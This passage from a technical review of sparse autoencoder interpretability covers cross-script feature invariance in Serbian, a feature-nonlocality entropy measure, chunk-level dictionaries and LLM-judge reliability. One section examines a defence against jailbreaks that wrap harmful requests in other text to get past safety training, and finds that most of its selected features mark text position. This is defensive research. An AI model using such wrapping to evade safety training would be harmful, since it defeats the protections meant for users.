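At layer 53, the features miss 7.3% of English rewordings but 30.1% of Serbian versions, averaged over the two scripts. One feature, labelled "musical instruments", fires on instructions for using a bow in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. Another, labelled "ceremony", misses only the Serbian Latin version of a sentence about crowds in Rome watching a ceremony on large screens.

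Part of the gap between English and Serbian comes from how Karne selected the features. The Russian paraphrase is a translation of the English rewording, so a feature that fires on one is likely to fire on the other. Karne didn't use Serbian in the selection. The fourfold difference is therefore an upper bound, as the paper acknowledges. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem. The features fail to fire on Cyrillic 1.02 times as often as on Latin at layer 16, and 1.35 times as often at layer 53.

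The study also reports how often the same features fail to fire on unrelated sentences, which makes it possible to calculate their average invariance. At layer 53, for example, they miss 94.5% of unrelated English sentences and 7.3% of English rewordings, so their invariance is 87.2 percentage points. The same subtraction works for translations:

| Layer | English rewording | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
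|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 63.5 | 56.6 | 56.3 |
| 31 | 72.1 | 63.6 | 62.6 |
| 53 | 87.2 | 69.7 | 61.7 |

These features miss Serbian Cyrillic more often in deeper layers, but their invariance in Cyrillic is slightly higher at layer 53 than at layer 16, because the features at layer 16 also fire on more than a fifth of unrelated sentences. The gap between English and Cyrillic widens from 7 points to about 25. Deeper features become more selective for content, but much of the improvement is limited to English. The values for layer 16 are uncertain, since the 95% interval for its miss rate on unrelated English runs from 68% to 92%.

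These averages are weak evidence about any one feature. At layer 53, the results come from 555 features and 1,392 feature-sentence pairs, or about 2.5 sentences per feature. With so few sentences, a single miss can change a feature's score by a third or more.

Some misses are not failures to recognise the labelled concept, because the feature responds to something its label leaves out. Karne inspected 60 misses by hand. The label at least partly fitted the feature's top activations in 92% of them, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in the missed sentence in only 58%. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" had fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. Such a miss shows only that the property the feature responded to didn't carry over to Serbian.

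Karne attributes the differences between languages to how often the model saw each form in training. English accounts for roughly 40% to 45% of pages in recent versions of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Russian accounts for 6% to 7% and Serbian for about 0.25%. An older estimate puts Serbian usage at about 70% Latin script and 30% Cyrillic. The miss rates follow the same order. Results for the smaller models, with labels from Gemini, suggest that model size also matters. At the deepest layer tested in each model, the average miss rate for Serbian was 54% with 1 billion parameters, 33% with 12 billion and 26% with 27 billion.

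Tokenization could also contribute, since the tokenizer splits the same Serbian words into more pieces in Cyrillic. The study checked whether token counts affect overlap, but not whether they affect misses. Some misses might also come from features that were barely active. Each SAE feature has its own activation threshold, and at layer 31, 11.6% of active features were within 10% of theirs. If one of these activated slightly less, it could fall below its threshold and count as a complete miss. A more general feature might also fire in place of the missing one, and the model may then still represent much of the content.

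### Why romanised text gives a different answer

The Serbian results seem to contradict those of Verma and colleagues, who wrote languages such as Hindi, Chinese and Russian in Latin letters and found largely separate features for the native and romanised versions. Their overlap was typically below 0.3, compared with 0.73 between the two Serbian scripts in Gemma 3. Romanised text also had almost no overlap with English, so it didn't simply activate English features.

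The most likely reason is that the studies counted different features. Karne counted every feature active on a sentence, whereas Verma and colleagues counted only features associated with a language. Their filter, much the same as that of Andrylie and colleagues, keeps only features that fire in nearly every example in some language, so it favours features that detect Devanagari letters or common Chinese characters over those for a topic. Features that detect characters ought to change when the script changes. When Verma and colleagues kept the script but shuffled the words in each sentence, the overlap in Llama 3 8B was about 0.60, compared with about 0.25 for romanisation. Features that mainly detect a script or common words would produce this pattern.

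Unfamiliarity is another possible reason, because a model sees much less romanised Hindi than Serbian in Latin script. Verma and colleagues argue against this by showing that larger models can translate romanised text into English. Measured by similarity to a reference translation, Llama 3 8B scored 0.67 on romanised Russian and 0.75 on Russian in its native script, which is good evidence for their argument. The evidence from Japanese is weak, since the same scores were 0.14 and 0.67.

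Romanisation can also remove information, though the Serbian conversion does not. *One Script Instead of Hundreds?* (2026) gives the example of a common romanisation tool that deletes the accents marking tone in Vietnamese. Different Chinese characters can also have the same spelling in Latin letters. But lost information can't be the whole explanation, because romanised Russian keeps enough for a good translation and still had low overlap with the Cyrillic original.

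The SAEs also differed. Verma and colleagues used SAEs for MLP blocks in Llama and Gemma 2, while Karne used SAEs for the residual stream, mostly in Gemma 3. Counting all active features for romanised Russian in Gemma 3 with Karne's SAEs would show how much of the disagreement comes from the selection of features. Both results can be true, because a model can have separate features for recognising each script and still share most of the features that represent what a sentence is about.

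### What the last token leaves out

Both Serbian studies record features only at the last token of each text. In the example sentences this is usually a full stop, which is probably the same token in both scripts even when the rest of the sentence has completely different tokens. Unrelated sentences also end in full stops, so the baseline includes the effect of this shared token, and chance correction should remove much of it.

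Measuring at the full stop also affects which features the studies can find. A feature for the word "skier" would fire at that word and probably not at the end of the sentence. The full stop comes after the rest of the sentence, so the features active there are more likely to represent the sentence as a whole. Measuring there leaves out many of the features most closely tied to particular words, and probably makes the dictionary look less sensitive to script and wording than it is. A "miss" also means only that a feature didn't fire at the full stop. The feature for Olympic athletes that missed a Cyrillic sentence about a visually impaired skier may have fired earlier in that sentence.

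The comparison between script and wording is uneven for a similar reason. Changing the alphabet keeps the word order, so the same word always comes just before the full stop, but a paraphrase can end with a different word. In an example that Karne gave the native speakers, *The committee voted to approve the budget on Tuesday* becomes *On Tuesday, the committee approved the budget by vote*. Some of the features that differ at the full stop may represent the last word or phrase, so the lower overlap for paraphrases may partly reflect the change in order.

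Karne also tried two ways of combining feature activations across all the tokens in a text. Averaging them kept the order of the four comparisons, but the results varied erratically between layers. Taking each feature's highest activation gave overlaps close to 1, possibly because the start-of-text marker is the same in every text and can activate many features. Karne chose the last token because only this method cleanly separated related texts from their baselines. That choice is reasonable for detecting shared meaning, but less neutral for estimating how much of a dictionary is abstract.

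Measuring the features at matching words would avoid some of these problems. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for English prompts by measuring at a stretch of text they kept unchanged while altering the rest. In all 27 SAEs they tested, adding irrelevant context or a formatting wrapper shifted the features more than small changes to punctuation or words did. Every Serbian word has an exact counterpart in the other alphabet, so an experimenter could compare the two versions of a sentence at the end of each word. This comparison would also include features for particular words.

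## Dependence on context: the nonlocality measure

Testing features on rewordings and other scripts requires matched texts, and identifying which features represent content also requires labels from a language model. Lin and colleagues propose a score that requires neither. Feature nonlocality (FNL) measures how many positions in a text influence a feature's activation. A feature that fires on every "Robert" depends almost entirely on one token, while a feature for hedged writing may depend on a whole passage. They hypothesize that features that draw on more of the text tend to be more abstract.

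### The definition

Let $z_a(T, \mathcal{P})$ be the activation of feature $a$ at position $T$ of a text $\mathcal{P}$, and let $\mathbf{x}_t$ be the model's input vector for the token at position $t$. The influence of position $t$ is

$$J_a(t, T, \mathcal{P}) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial z_a(T, \mathcal{P})}{\partial \mathbf{x}_t} \right\rVert_2^2 .$$

The derivative is a vector that describes how the activation responds to a small change in $\mathbf{x}_t$, and $J_a$ is its squared length. Dividing by the total over all positions gives a probability distribution, and the FNL for this text is the entropy of that distribution:

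$$p_t = \frac{J_a(t, T, \mathcal{P})}{\sum_{s \le T} J_a(s, T, \mathcal{P})}, \qquad H(a, \mathcal{P}) = -\sum_{t \le T} p_t \log_2 p_t .$$

Token entropy uses the same formula, but over vocabulary entries instead of positions in one text. The logarithm here has base 2, so the unit is bits. A feature's overall FNL is the average over the texts in a corpus $\mathcal{D}$ where its activation exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

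$$H(a, \mathcal{D}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}'|} \sum_{\mathcal{P} \in \mathcal{D}'} H(a, \mathcal{P}), \qquad \mathcal{D}' = \{\mathcal{P} \in \mathcal{D} \mid z_a(T, \mathcal{P}) > \tau\} .$$

In most of their experiments, Lin and colleagues take a feature's 32 strongest firings and the 128-token window ending at each one, so the measure's maximum is about 7 bits. They leave out the first position of each window because it receives a lot of attention whatever token is there.

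### Two features worked through

Two made-up sentences show the calculation. In "Yesterday my old friend and neighbour met Robert", a feature for the name fires on the last word. In "It might rain but nobody can be sure", a feature for uncertainty fires on the last word. Suppose every word is one token and the derivatives have the lengths below, with zero for all other words.

| Feature | Influential words | Length of derivative | $J$ | $p$ | $-p\log_2 p$ |
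|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Robert | 3 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.14 |
| Name | met | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| Uncertainty | might, nobody, sure | 2 each | 4 each | 0.25 each | 0.5 each |
| Uncertainty | rain, but, can, be | 1 each | 1 each | 0.0625 each | 0.25 each |

For the name feature, the influences add up to 10, which gives shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.47 bits. For the uncertainty feature, they add up to 16, and the entropy is 3 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.25 = 2.5 bits. The number of "effective positions" is $2^H$, which is 1.4 for the name feature and 5.7 for the uncertainty feature.

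Real features differ even more. At layer 12 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, a feature for "Robert" has an FNL of about 1 bit (two effective positions). A feature for words that introduce relative clauses has an FNL of 3.2 bits (about nine positions), and one for expressions of uncertainty has an FNL of 5.0 bits (32 positions).

The derivative describes only small changes. If an activation has levelled off, a slight change to a word may barely affect it, even though deleting the word would switch the feature off. Lin and colleagues also note that other formulas could replace the entropy and leave a comparison for later work.

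### Agreement with other tests

Lin and colleagues checked FNL against an existing measure by repeating Ma and colleagues' token injection test on 100 features from the DeepSeek-R1 version of Llama 8B. They classified a feature as token-driven if its activation rose by at least 0.8 standard deviations, and as context-dependent if the effect was below 0.2 or not significant.

| Layer | Dictionary size | Rank correlation of FNL with injection effect | Pairs in the expected order | Mean FNL, token-driven | Mean FNL, context-dependent |
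|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 32,000 | −0.41 | 81% | 4.03 | 4.57 |
| 11 | about 32,000 | −0.42 | 77% | 4.13 | 4.59 |
| 12 | about 32,000 | −0.46 | 84% | 4.19 | 4.71 |
| 19 | 65,536 | −0.39 | 73% | 4.38 | 4.68 |

The "pairs" column gives the probability that a randomly chosen context-dependent feature has a higher FNL than a randomly chosen token-driven one. A value of 50% would mean FNL did no better than chance, and 100% would mean every context-dependent feature scored above every token-driven one. At 73%, the token-driven feature scores higher in roughly one pair in four.

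These pairs leave out the features with intermediate injection effects, which are presumably the hardest to classify. At layer 19, there were 46 token-driven features, 21 context-dependent ones and 33 in between. With so few features, the 73% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the differences between layers may be due to chance.

The two means are also close (21 and 26 effective positions at layer 19). So even features that a few inserted words can activate respond to small changes across much of a passage when they fire in real text. No fixed cut-off in bits would separate the two groups well.

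In another check, Lin and colleagues measured what fraction of each feature's activation remained after a text was paraphrased, and what fraction remained after its tokens were shuffled, which keeps the words but destroys most of the meaning. The robustness score is the first fraction minus the second, using medians over many texts. A feature that keeps 80% of its activation after a paraphrase and 30% after a shuffle scores 0.5. Across 96 features, this score had a rank correlation of 0.27 with FNL. The correlation is statistically significant (p = 0.011) but weak, and accounts for only about 7% of the variation in ranks.

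The robustness score can also miss features that track the subject of a text. A feature for cookery might keep 80% of its activation after both changes, because a shuffled recipe is still full of cookery words, and it would then score 0. The score therefore rewards dependence on word order as well as on meaning.

A more basic limitation is that neither check measures abstractness directly. Many of the context-dependent features that Ma and colleagues examined responded to stock phrases such as "We are given". Separating context-dependent features from token-driven ones is useful, but some context-dependent features detect a style of writing.

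FNL at least differs from existing scores. One of these, ReasonScore, ranks features by how strongly they fire on a list of words typical of reasoning. Its rank correlation with FNL was −0.21 across 98 features, so FNL doesn't simply measure how strongly a feature fires on those words.

### Safety features that detect the start of a text

Lin and colleagues also used FNL to examine features that had worked in a safety application. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues built a defence against prompts that wrap a harmful request in other text to get past a model's safety training. They compared the features active on the request's words with and without the wrapper, and selected those that changed most consistently. Steering with these features made models safer. This could be because the features recognise harmful intent.

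Lin and colleagues repeated the selection on the DeepSeek-R1 version of Llama 8B, which was not among the four models in the original study. Of the 25 features they selected, 21 had an FNL of zero. These 21 fire almost only on the first token of an unwrapped request. No text comes before that token, so only one position can have influence, and the entropy is zero by definition. The other four respond to content.

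The selection method makes this kind of mistake likely. A request on its own starts at the first position, and a wrapper moves it to a later one. A feature that marks the start of a text therefore changes between the two versions, just as a feature for harmful intent might. Assogba and colleagues exclude features that change in more than 95% of the pairs, since such changes probably come from the template, but in the repeat most of the features that passed this filter were still positional.

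Lin and colleagues then steered the two groups separately and tested the model on 404 requests in a type of wrapper that the selection had not used:

| Steering | Strength | Safe responses, wrapped requests | Safe responses, unwrapped requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 51.1% | 96.3% |
| All 25 features | 3.19 | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| 21 positional features | 2.04 | 91.1% | 91.5% |
| 4 content features | 2.40 | 50.4% | 95.4% |
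| Random direction | 2.04 | 63.0% | 94.3% |
| Random direction | 3.19 | 77.5% | 96.6% |

The positional features account for the improvement, and the content features contribute nothing. But a random direction at the same strength as all 25 features produces about 70% of their gain, so much of the effect doesn't depend on which features are in the set. FNL also wasn't needed for this discovery, since a list of the positions where each feature fires would have identified the same 21 features.

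The audit shows that steering can succeed without abstractness, which is possible because a feature's effect on the output can differ from what makes it fire. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives an example of this difference in which a feature that fires strongly on "primary" steers badly, and at high strength the model just repeats "school". Features that steer well can be only weakly connected to the words that activate them.

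Steering with high-FNL features was also inconclusive. When Lin and colleagues amplified the fifth of the dictionary's features with the highest FNL, the DeepSeek-R1 model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 86.5% to 91.1%. But it also rose to 90.3% when they amplified the lowest fifth and to 90.1% when they amplified a random fifth. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B, steering with high-FNL features brought no clear gain over the unsteered model.

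Labels are unreliable evidence for a different reason, because features with similar labels can have very different FNL values. Three features at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B have nearly the same automatic label, about conditional language and uncertainty or possibility, but their median FNL values are 5.1, 3.2 and 1.4 bits, or about 34, 9 and 3 effective positions. Two others have exactly the same label, about references to specific individuals or names, but differ by more than a bit. Lin and colleagues give the example of "beauty", which could label a feature that detects the word or one that recognises a beautiful scene from its description. Labels can also miss entirely that a feature represents position, as *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* shows by comparing position features with their automatic descriptions.

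### Distant text for a shallow reason, and broad ideas in one word

Despite its name, FNL depends on how many positions share the influence, not on how far away they are. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) describes a feature that fires on text inside square brackets, mainly because of the earlier open bracket. If half of the influence came from a bracket 60 tokens back and half from the current token, the FNL would be 1 bit, the same as if the two were adjacent. That low score seems right, because noticing an open bracket requires no grasp of meaning.

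Features that detect repetition can score low or high. Induction features fire when a token appears for a second time and the model can predict what follows from the first time. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) identifies 586 candidates in a two-layer model, of which 450 passed a test for this behaviour, compared with 3 of 500 control features. If the current token and the two tokens of the earlier pair had equal influence, FNL would be $\log_2 3$, or 1.6 bits. If a feature detected the repetition of a whole passage, with equal influence from 20 tokens and their 20 earlier copies, it would score 5.3 bits, more than the feature for uncertainty.

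Counting is the clearest case where FNL could be misleading. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a small circuit that tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far. Suppose a feature computes such an average directly from the input vectors, with $\mathbf{v}$ as the direction that signals an open bracket:

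$$z = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x}_t, \qquad \frac{\partial z}{\partial \mathbf{x}_t} = \frac{\mathbf{v}}{T} .$$

The derivative is the same at every position, including those without a bracket, so every position has a share of $1/T$. A feature that only counts brackets therefore has an FNL of $\log_2 T$, the highest possible value. A sharper detector that ignored small changes to non-bracket tokens would score lower.

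Larger models also have features that count. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) found families of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that represent the number of characters in the current line, which the model computes by adding up token lengths. Such a feature has to use every token in the line, whatever the text is about. Neither this study nor the one on brackets reports FNL, so the high scores for both kinds of feature are predictions from the definition.

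Features for broad ideas can have a low FNL. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a feature for phrases about quality, reliability or suitability and another for expressions of approval each have an FNL of 1.5 bits. These ideas are broad, but a single word such as "reliable" can be enough to convey them. In the same dictionary, features for conjunctions and clauses that add information score between 4.3 and 4.6 bits. Ranking features by FNL would therefore place a grammatical connective above the idea of quality, which makes sense if "abstract" means dependent on context, but not if it means broad.

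### Layers, models and dictionary sizes

Lin and colleagues compared layers most thoroughly. In Gemma 2 2B, average FNL rises through the first half of the network and levels off around layers 13 to 16 of 26. They found the same pattern in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, on encyclopaedia text, mathematics problems and Python code.

Most of this rise may have little to do with the dictionaries. The measure can also be computed for the whole residual stream vector, and the features broadly follow its curve. Each round of attention can bring in information from more positions, so later activations can depend on more of the context even if the features are no more abstract. Lin and colleagues call the trend suggestive but not conclusive. Subtracting the residual stream's value from the features' values at each layer, or repeating the measurement on a model with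 random weights, would help separate the two explanations.

They compare the shape of the curve across models but do not rank models by FNL. Feature rankings are also less stable in some models than in others. The average rank correlation across the three kinds of text is 0.72–0.88 in Gemma 2 2B, depending on the layer, but only 0.40–0.61 in Llama 3 8B. Correcting for noise raises the Llama range only to 0.53–0.67, so a feature's FNL in Llama depends considerably on the text used to measure it.

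Absolute values also depend on how the first position is treated and on the window length. FNL rises as the window grows from a few tokens, then levels off well below the maximum. The layer curve for Gemma 2 2B uses 64-token windows and most other results use 128, so even values within the study are not always on the same scale.

The study has no controlled comparison of dictionary sizes. The injection test used dictionaries of about 32,000 and 65,536 features, but they came from different research groups and covered different layers. Scanning a full dictionary takes seven to eight hours on four high-end GPUs, so measuring several sizes at one layer would be feasible but would take a lot of compute.

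## Language-model judges of concept level in chunk-level dictionaries

FNL measures how much of a text a feature depends on, but not whether the texts that activate it share an idea. Nobody can read those texts for tens of thousands of features, so researchers ask a language model to judge them. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used such a judge to estimate what share of all the features in a dictionary represent concepts. The share was about twice as high in a dictionary trained on averaged spans of text as in an ordinary one.

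### One code for a span of text

An ordinary SAE encodes every token separately. Wang and colleagues instead divided documents into chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and averaged the model's activations over each chunk. For a chunk $A$ of $L$ tokens with activations $\mathbf{h}_1, \dots, \mathbf{h}_L$, the average is

$$\boldsymbol{\mu}_A = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \mathbf{h}_t .$$

The SAE encodes this vector, so the whole chunk gets a single set of active features. In Mean-Chunk, the decoder has to reconstruct $\boldsymbol{\mu}_A$. In Cross-Chunk, it has to predict $\boldsymbol{\mu}_B$, the average of a neighbouring chunk in the same document, from $\boldsymbol{\mu}_A$, and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_A$ from $\boldsymbol{\mu}_B$. The language model processes the two chunks separately, so neither chunk's text affects the other's activations. If two neighbouring passages about a volcano share few words,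 the SAE can predict one from the other mainly by keeping information about the subject. A third version, Joint-Chunk, combines both tasks.

Averaging by itself favours broad properties. Suppose each activation is the sum of a topic vector, which is the same throughout the chunk, and a word-specific vector that varies independently around zero. In the average of 64 tokens, the topic vector keeps its full length, but the expected squared length of the word-specific part falls by a factor of 64. The contribution of a repeated word, or of a format used throughout the chunk, shrinks much less, so Mean-Chunk features can still represent surface form.

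Wang and colleagues compared these dictionaries with two token-level ones, BatchTopK and Temporal. BatchTopK is a form of TopK that limits the average number of active features instead of the number on each input. Temporal also encourages neighbouring tokens to activate similar features. All the dictionaries came from layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B and had 65,536 features, with an average of 128 active at a time.

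Both kinds of SAE were also trained on the same billion tokens of the Pile, which gives a token-level SAE a billion vectors to learn from but a chunk-level SAE only about five million. The 128 active features describe a single token in a token-level SAE, but up to 512 tokens in a chunk-level one.

### The census

Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 features at random from each dictionary. For each feature, they collected ten passages that activate it strongly, all from different documents. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, saw the passages but not the type of SAE or the strength of the activations. It assigned each feature to one of three levels:

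- Level 0: no rule covers at least six of the passages.
- Level 1: a rule about surface form, by itself, explains at least eight.
- Level 2: a single concept is the best explanation for at least six.

The judge also recorded whether a surface rule alone could explain the pattern. Surface rules include particular words, fixed phrases, punctuation, markup and the spelling of code. A feature passed only if it was at level 2, at least six passages matched the concept, and no surface rule alone could explain the pattern.

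Two made-up features show how this works. Eight of the first feature's ten passages describe people who drop a plan after a setback, such as hikers who turn back at a flooded path, a surgeon who changes procedure after finding scar tissue, and a programmer who undoes a faulty update. The other two passages are unrelated. No word or phrase links the eight, so the feature passes. The second feature fires on ten passages that contain "wait", including a recipe that says to wait ten minutes and a complaint about a long wait for a bus. The concept of delay fits all ten, but so does the rule "contains the word *wait*", so the feature fails.

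In the Mean-Chunk dictionary, 348 of the 1,000 features (34.8%) passed, compared with 17.2% for BatchTopK and about 16.8% for Temporal. The 95% intervals for Mean-Chunk and BatchTopK are roughly 32–38% and 15–20%, so the random choice of features can't explain the gap between them. These intervals don't account for errors by the judge or variation between SAE training runs.

Whether a single feature reaches the threshold of six also depends partly on chance. If half of a feature's strong passages fit a concept, a random sample of ten has a 38% chance of including at least six that fit. If 70% fit, the chance is 85%.

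The rule also treats named entities as surface form. A feature like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge would probably fail if all its passages named the bridge, even if it also fired on the bridge's name in Korean. Failing it makes sense if "abstract" means broad, but not if it means independent of language. Since the Pile is mostly English, a feature can also pass without firing on translations. In the Serbian experiments, features with content labels often did not fire on translated text.

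The passages shown to the judge may also have suited chunk-level features better. The published prompt doesn't mention marking the token on which a feature fires. If the passages were unmarked, the judge would have found token-level features harder to interpret, because a token-level feature could be responding to one clause in a long passage, while a chunk-level feature responds to the whole passage.

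### Removing the cue words

A judge can find a real concept in ten passages even if the feature responds to something that merely accompanies it. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested how features respond to text that expresses a concept without its usual words, and to text that uses those words without the concept. They used five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking, in which someone revises an earlier choice after an obstacle or new information. For example, "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" expresses backtracking without the word "wait", while "Please wait by the entrance" uses the word without expressing backtracking.

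Another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, wrote 500 passages for each kind of reasoning. Wang and colleagues used 400 of each kind to find the feature in each dictionary that best separated that kind from the other four and from ordinary text. They set each feature's detection threshold so that the feature would flag at most 5% of 208 ordinary documents. For each of the remaining 100 passages, DeepSeek wrote one new passage that kept the reasoning but avoided cue words and another that kept cue words but had no such reasoning. Ma and colleagues had mostly tested features by adding cue words to ordinary text, so the passages without cue words reverse that test.

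The Mean-Chunk feature detected 66% of the backtracking passages without cue words. The features from both token-level dictionaries detected fewer than 5%, no more than the false-alarm rate they were allowed on ordinary text. With 100 passages, the margin of error on the 66% is about 9 percentage points, so the gap is too large to be due to chance.

However, the test's design put the token-level features at a disadvantage, because the words that DeepSeek had to avoid included the ones on which those features had fired in the original passages. The result is good evidence that the two features relied on these words, but it does not show that a token-level dictionary cannot represent backtracking. The test also used only one feature from each dictionary per kind of reasoning, and several token-level features together might have done better.

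The scoring procedure also affects the results. When Wang and colleagues averaged the BatchTopK features over 128-token chunks and reset the threshold, the backtracking feature's detection rate on the original passages fell by 31 percentage points. Its false-positive rate on passages that had only cue words fell by 24 points.

The summary score for all five kinds of reasoning averages how often a feature detects reasoning without cues and how often it ignores cues without reasoning. A feature that never fires gets 0% on the first and 100% on the second, so it scores 50%. BatchTopK scored 46.6% and Temporal 25.9%, both below that baseline. Joint-Chunk scored between 59.2% and 64.0% in three of its settings, a much smaller advantage than the backtracking result might suggest.

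Chunk-level features also did better on a retrieval test that needed no judge. The task was to take one chunk of a document and find another from the same document among 749 candidates, even though the two shared few words. When candidates were ranked by feature similarity, the correct chunk was in the top five 77.0% of the time for Cross-Chunk and 64.1% for Temporal.

### Turn-averaged features and the loss of detail

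A few months earlier, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, had averaged activations over each turn of a conversation, meaning one message from the user or one reply from the assistant. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on Qwen 2.5 7B activations from a public collection of a million chatbot conversations, one on turn averages and the other on individual tokens. With 128 active features per input, a 200-token reply has 128 feature activations to inspect in the turn-averaged SAE and 25,600 in the per-token SAE.

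In one example, a reply incorrectly states that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. The most active per-token features represent digits and arithmetic, while one of the most active turn-averaged features is labeled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". The label suggests that the SAE captured the mistake, but the feature may only detect this type of puzzle. If the model usually gets such puzzles wrong, the text that activates the feature most will contain wrong answers either way, and the language model that writes the label will mention them. Testing the feature on correct answers to the same puzzles would distinguish between the two explanations.

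Der and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge which features describe a turn more completely. Claude first summarized the turn in 24 fields, including topic, tone, certainty and intended audience. It then compared this summary with two equally long lists of feature labels and chose the more complete one. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 reports that Claude chose the turn-averaged features 77% of the time. The full paper reports 79.7% against per-token features ranked by their highest activation in the turn.

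The result reversed when the judge had to use the labels to pick the right turn out of ten. It chose correctly 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with per-token features, compared with 10% for guessing.

Both results are expected if averaging removes specific detail. A feature for the word "design" gives little information about a text as a whole, but it helps identify the one text in ten that uses the word. The summaries, however, had little room for such detail because Claude had instructions not to quote or paraphrase the turn and to describe even its topic abstractly. A preference for turn-averaged features in this test therefore means that they match a list of general properties better, not that they contain more information.

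Some of the detail may be lost because of how researchers summarise per-token features. When Der and colleagues ranked the same features by total activation over the turn instead of highest activation, the success rate fell from 95% to 87%. Ranking by total activation favours features that fire throughout a turn over those that fire strongly on one rare word. This drop accounts for 8 of the 21 percentage points between the two kinds of SAE.

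The loss also appears in the reconstruction errors, which don't depend on a judge. The turn-averaged SAE's error, as a fraction of the activations' squared length, was 0.10 on turn averages but 1.80 on single tokens, which is worse than the error of 1 from outputting all zeros. A nested SAE, in which half of the features also have to reconstruct the average, had errors of 0.12 on averages and 0.17 on tokens. It therefore kept most of both kinds of information, but the judge usually ranked its features below the others for completeness.

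### How reliable the judges are

A language-model judge can test for a shared concept, which token counts and token entropy can't do. For example, it could easily tell a feature for four synonyms from one for four unrelated fragments. Auto-interpretation scores can be high for single-token features in models with random weights. The census avoids this problem because its judge explicitly checks whether a surface rule is enough to explain the feature.

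Judges differ in the information they receive and in what they count as a concept. *fmxcoders* (2026), for example, describes a judge that gives each feature one score for meaning and another for surface form. Liu and Deng classified features by the output tokens those features promote, then used a judge to check the classification.

| Study | Judge | What the judge sees | What counts as conceptual |
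|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Flash | ten passages | one concept fits at least six, and no surface rule is sufficient |
| *fmxcoders* | GPT-4o mini | the tokens with the strongest activations, and up to two short contexts | meaning score above 0.7 and surface score below 0.3 |
| Liu and Deng | Llama 3 70B | five promoted output tokens | the tokens fit the study's definition of a semantic feature |

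The first two judges could classify a feature for "the" in mathematics differently. The judge given a list of top tokens would see little except "the" and would probably call the feature a surface pattern, while the judge given ten passages of mathematics might call it a concept. The percentages from such studies therefore can't be compared directly.

Small changes to the procedure can also affect the result. Der and colleagues tried writing the start of the judge's answer, a common way to get output in a fixed format. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, this reduced the average preference for turn-averaged features over the alternatives from 83.1% to 49.1%, which is no better than chance. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, it raised the preference from 62.7% to 82.7%. The judge preferred turn-averaged features in three of the four combinations of model and procedure, so the direction of the result is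 fairly secure, but its size is uncertain. As a check, Der and colleagues compared labels and summaries by the similarity of their text embeddings (vectors that represent meaning). Turn-averaged features came first again, although this method still relies on labels written by a language model.

The choice of examples may matter even more, judging by the July 2026 study by van der Ben and colleagues. They scored features of Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B, a multilingual model, while varying the text collection, the random sample of examples, the model that writes the labels, the labels' wording and the type of SAE. The sample of examples accounted for about half of the variance in the score for how well a label predicts activation strength, and more than 60% in the score for whether the strongest activations fit the label. The type of SAE accounted for at most 3% in seven of the eight combinations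 of score and model, and 15% in the eighth.

One Pythia feature got nearly identical labels in five draws, but its score for predicting activation strength ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The average of this score over about 240 features also varied, from −0.12 to 0.52. Chance differences between individual features would change such an average by only a few hundredths, so something common to all the features in a draw must have affected it. The average score on a simpler task, sorting passages by whether they activate the feature, stayed between 0.61 and 0.63.

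These scores test labels rather than concept level, so they can't be used to estimate the census's error. The census also depends on a small set of examples for each feature, and Wang and colleagues do not report repeating it with new passages or a second judge. Van der Ben and colleagues used the same model for all scoring, so we can't tell from their study how much the choice of judge matters either.

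A comparison between dictionaries is more reliable than an absolute percentage if the judge makes the same mistakes on both. It is less certain that the mistakes will be the same when one dictionary responds to single tokens and the other to whole passages.

### Why token entropy does not carry over

Token entropy needs no judge, but it requires an activation for each token, and a chunk-level feature has only one for the whole chunk. Assigning that activation to every token in the chunk would make almost any feature look abstract. Suppose a feature fires whenever a 128-token chunk contains the word "wait", which occurs once in each such chunk. Only 1/128 of its activation would fall on "wait", and the rest would be spread over the chunks' other tokens. The entropy would be close to that of ordinary text, although the feature detects a single word.

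Another possibility is to divide the activation among the tokens according to how much each contributes. Before the SAE sets negative values to zero and keeps only the strongest features, a feature's value is

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}_A + c = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}_t + c,$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ contains the feature's encoder weights and $c$ is a constant. Each token therefore contributes $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}_t / L$. Take two chunks of four tokens, with $c = -0.5$. If the values of $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}_t$ are 8, 0, −2 and −2 in the first chunk and 1, 1, 1 and 1 in the second, the average is 1 and the activation is 0.5 in both. The first activation comes from a single token and the second from all four equally, which the activation alone can't reveal.

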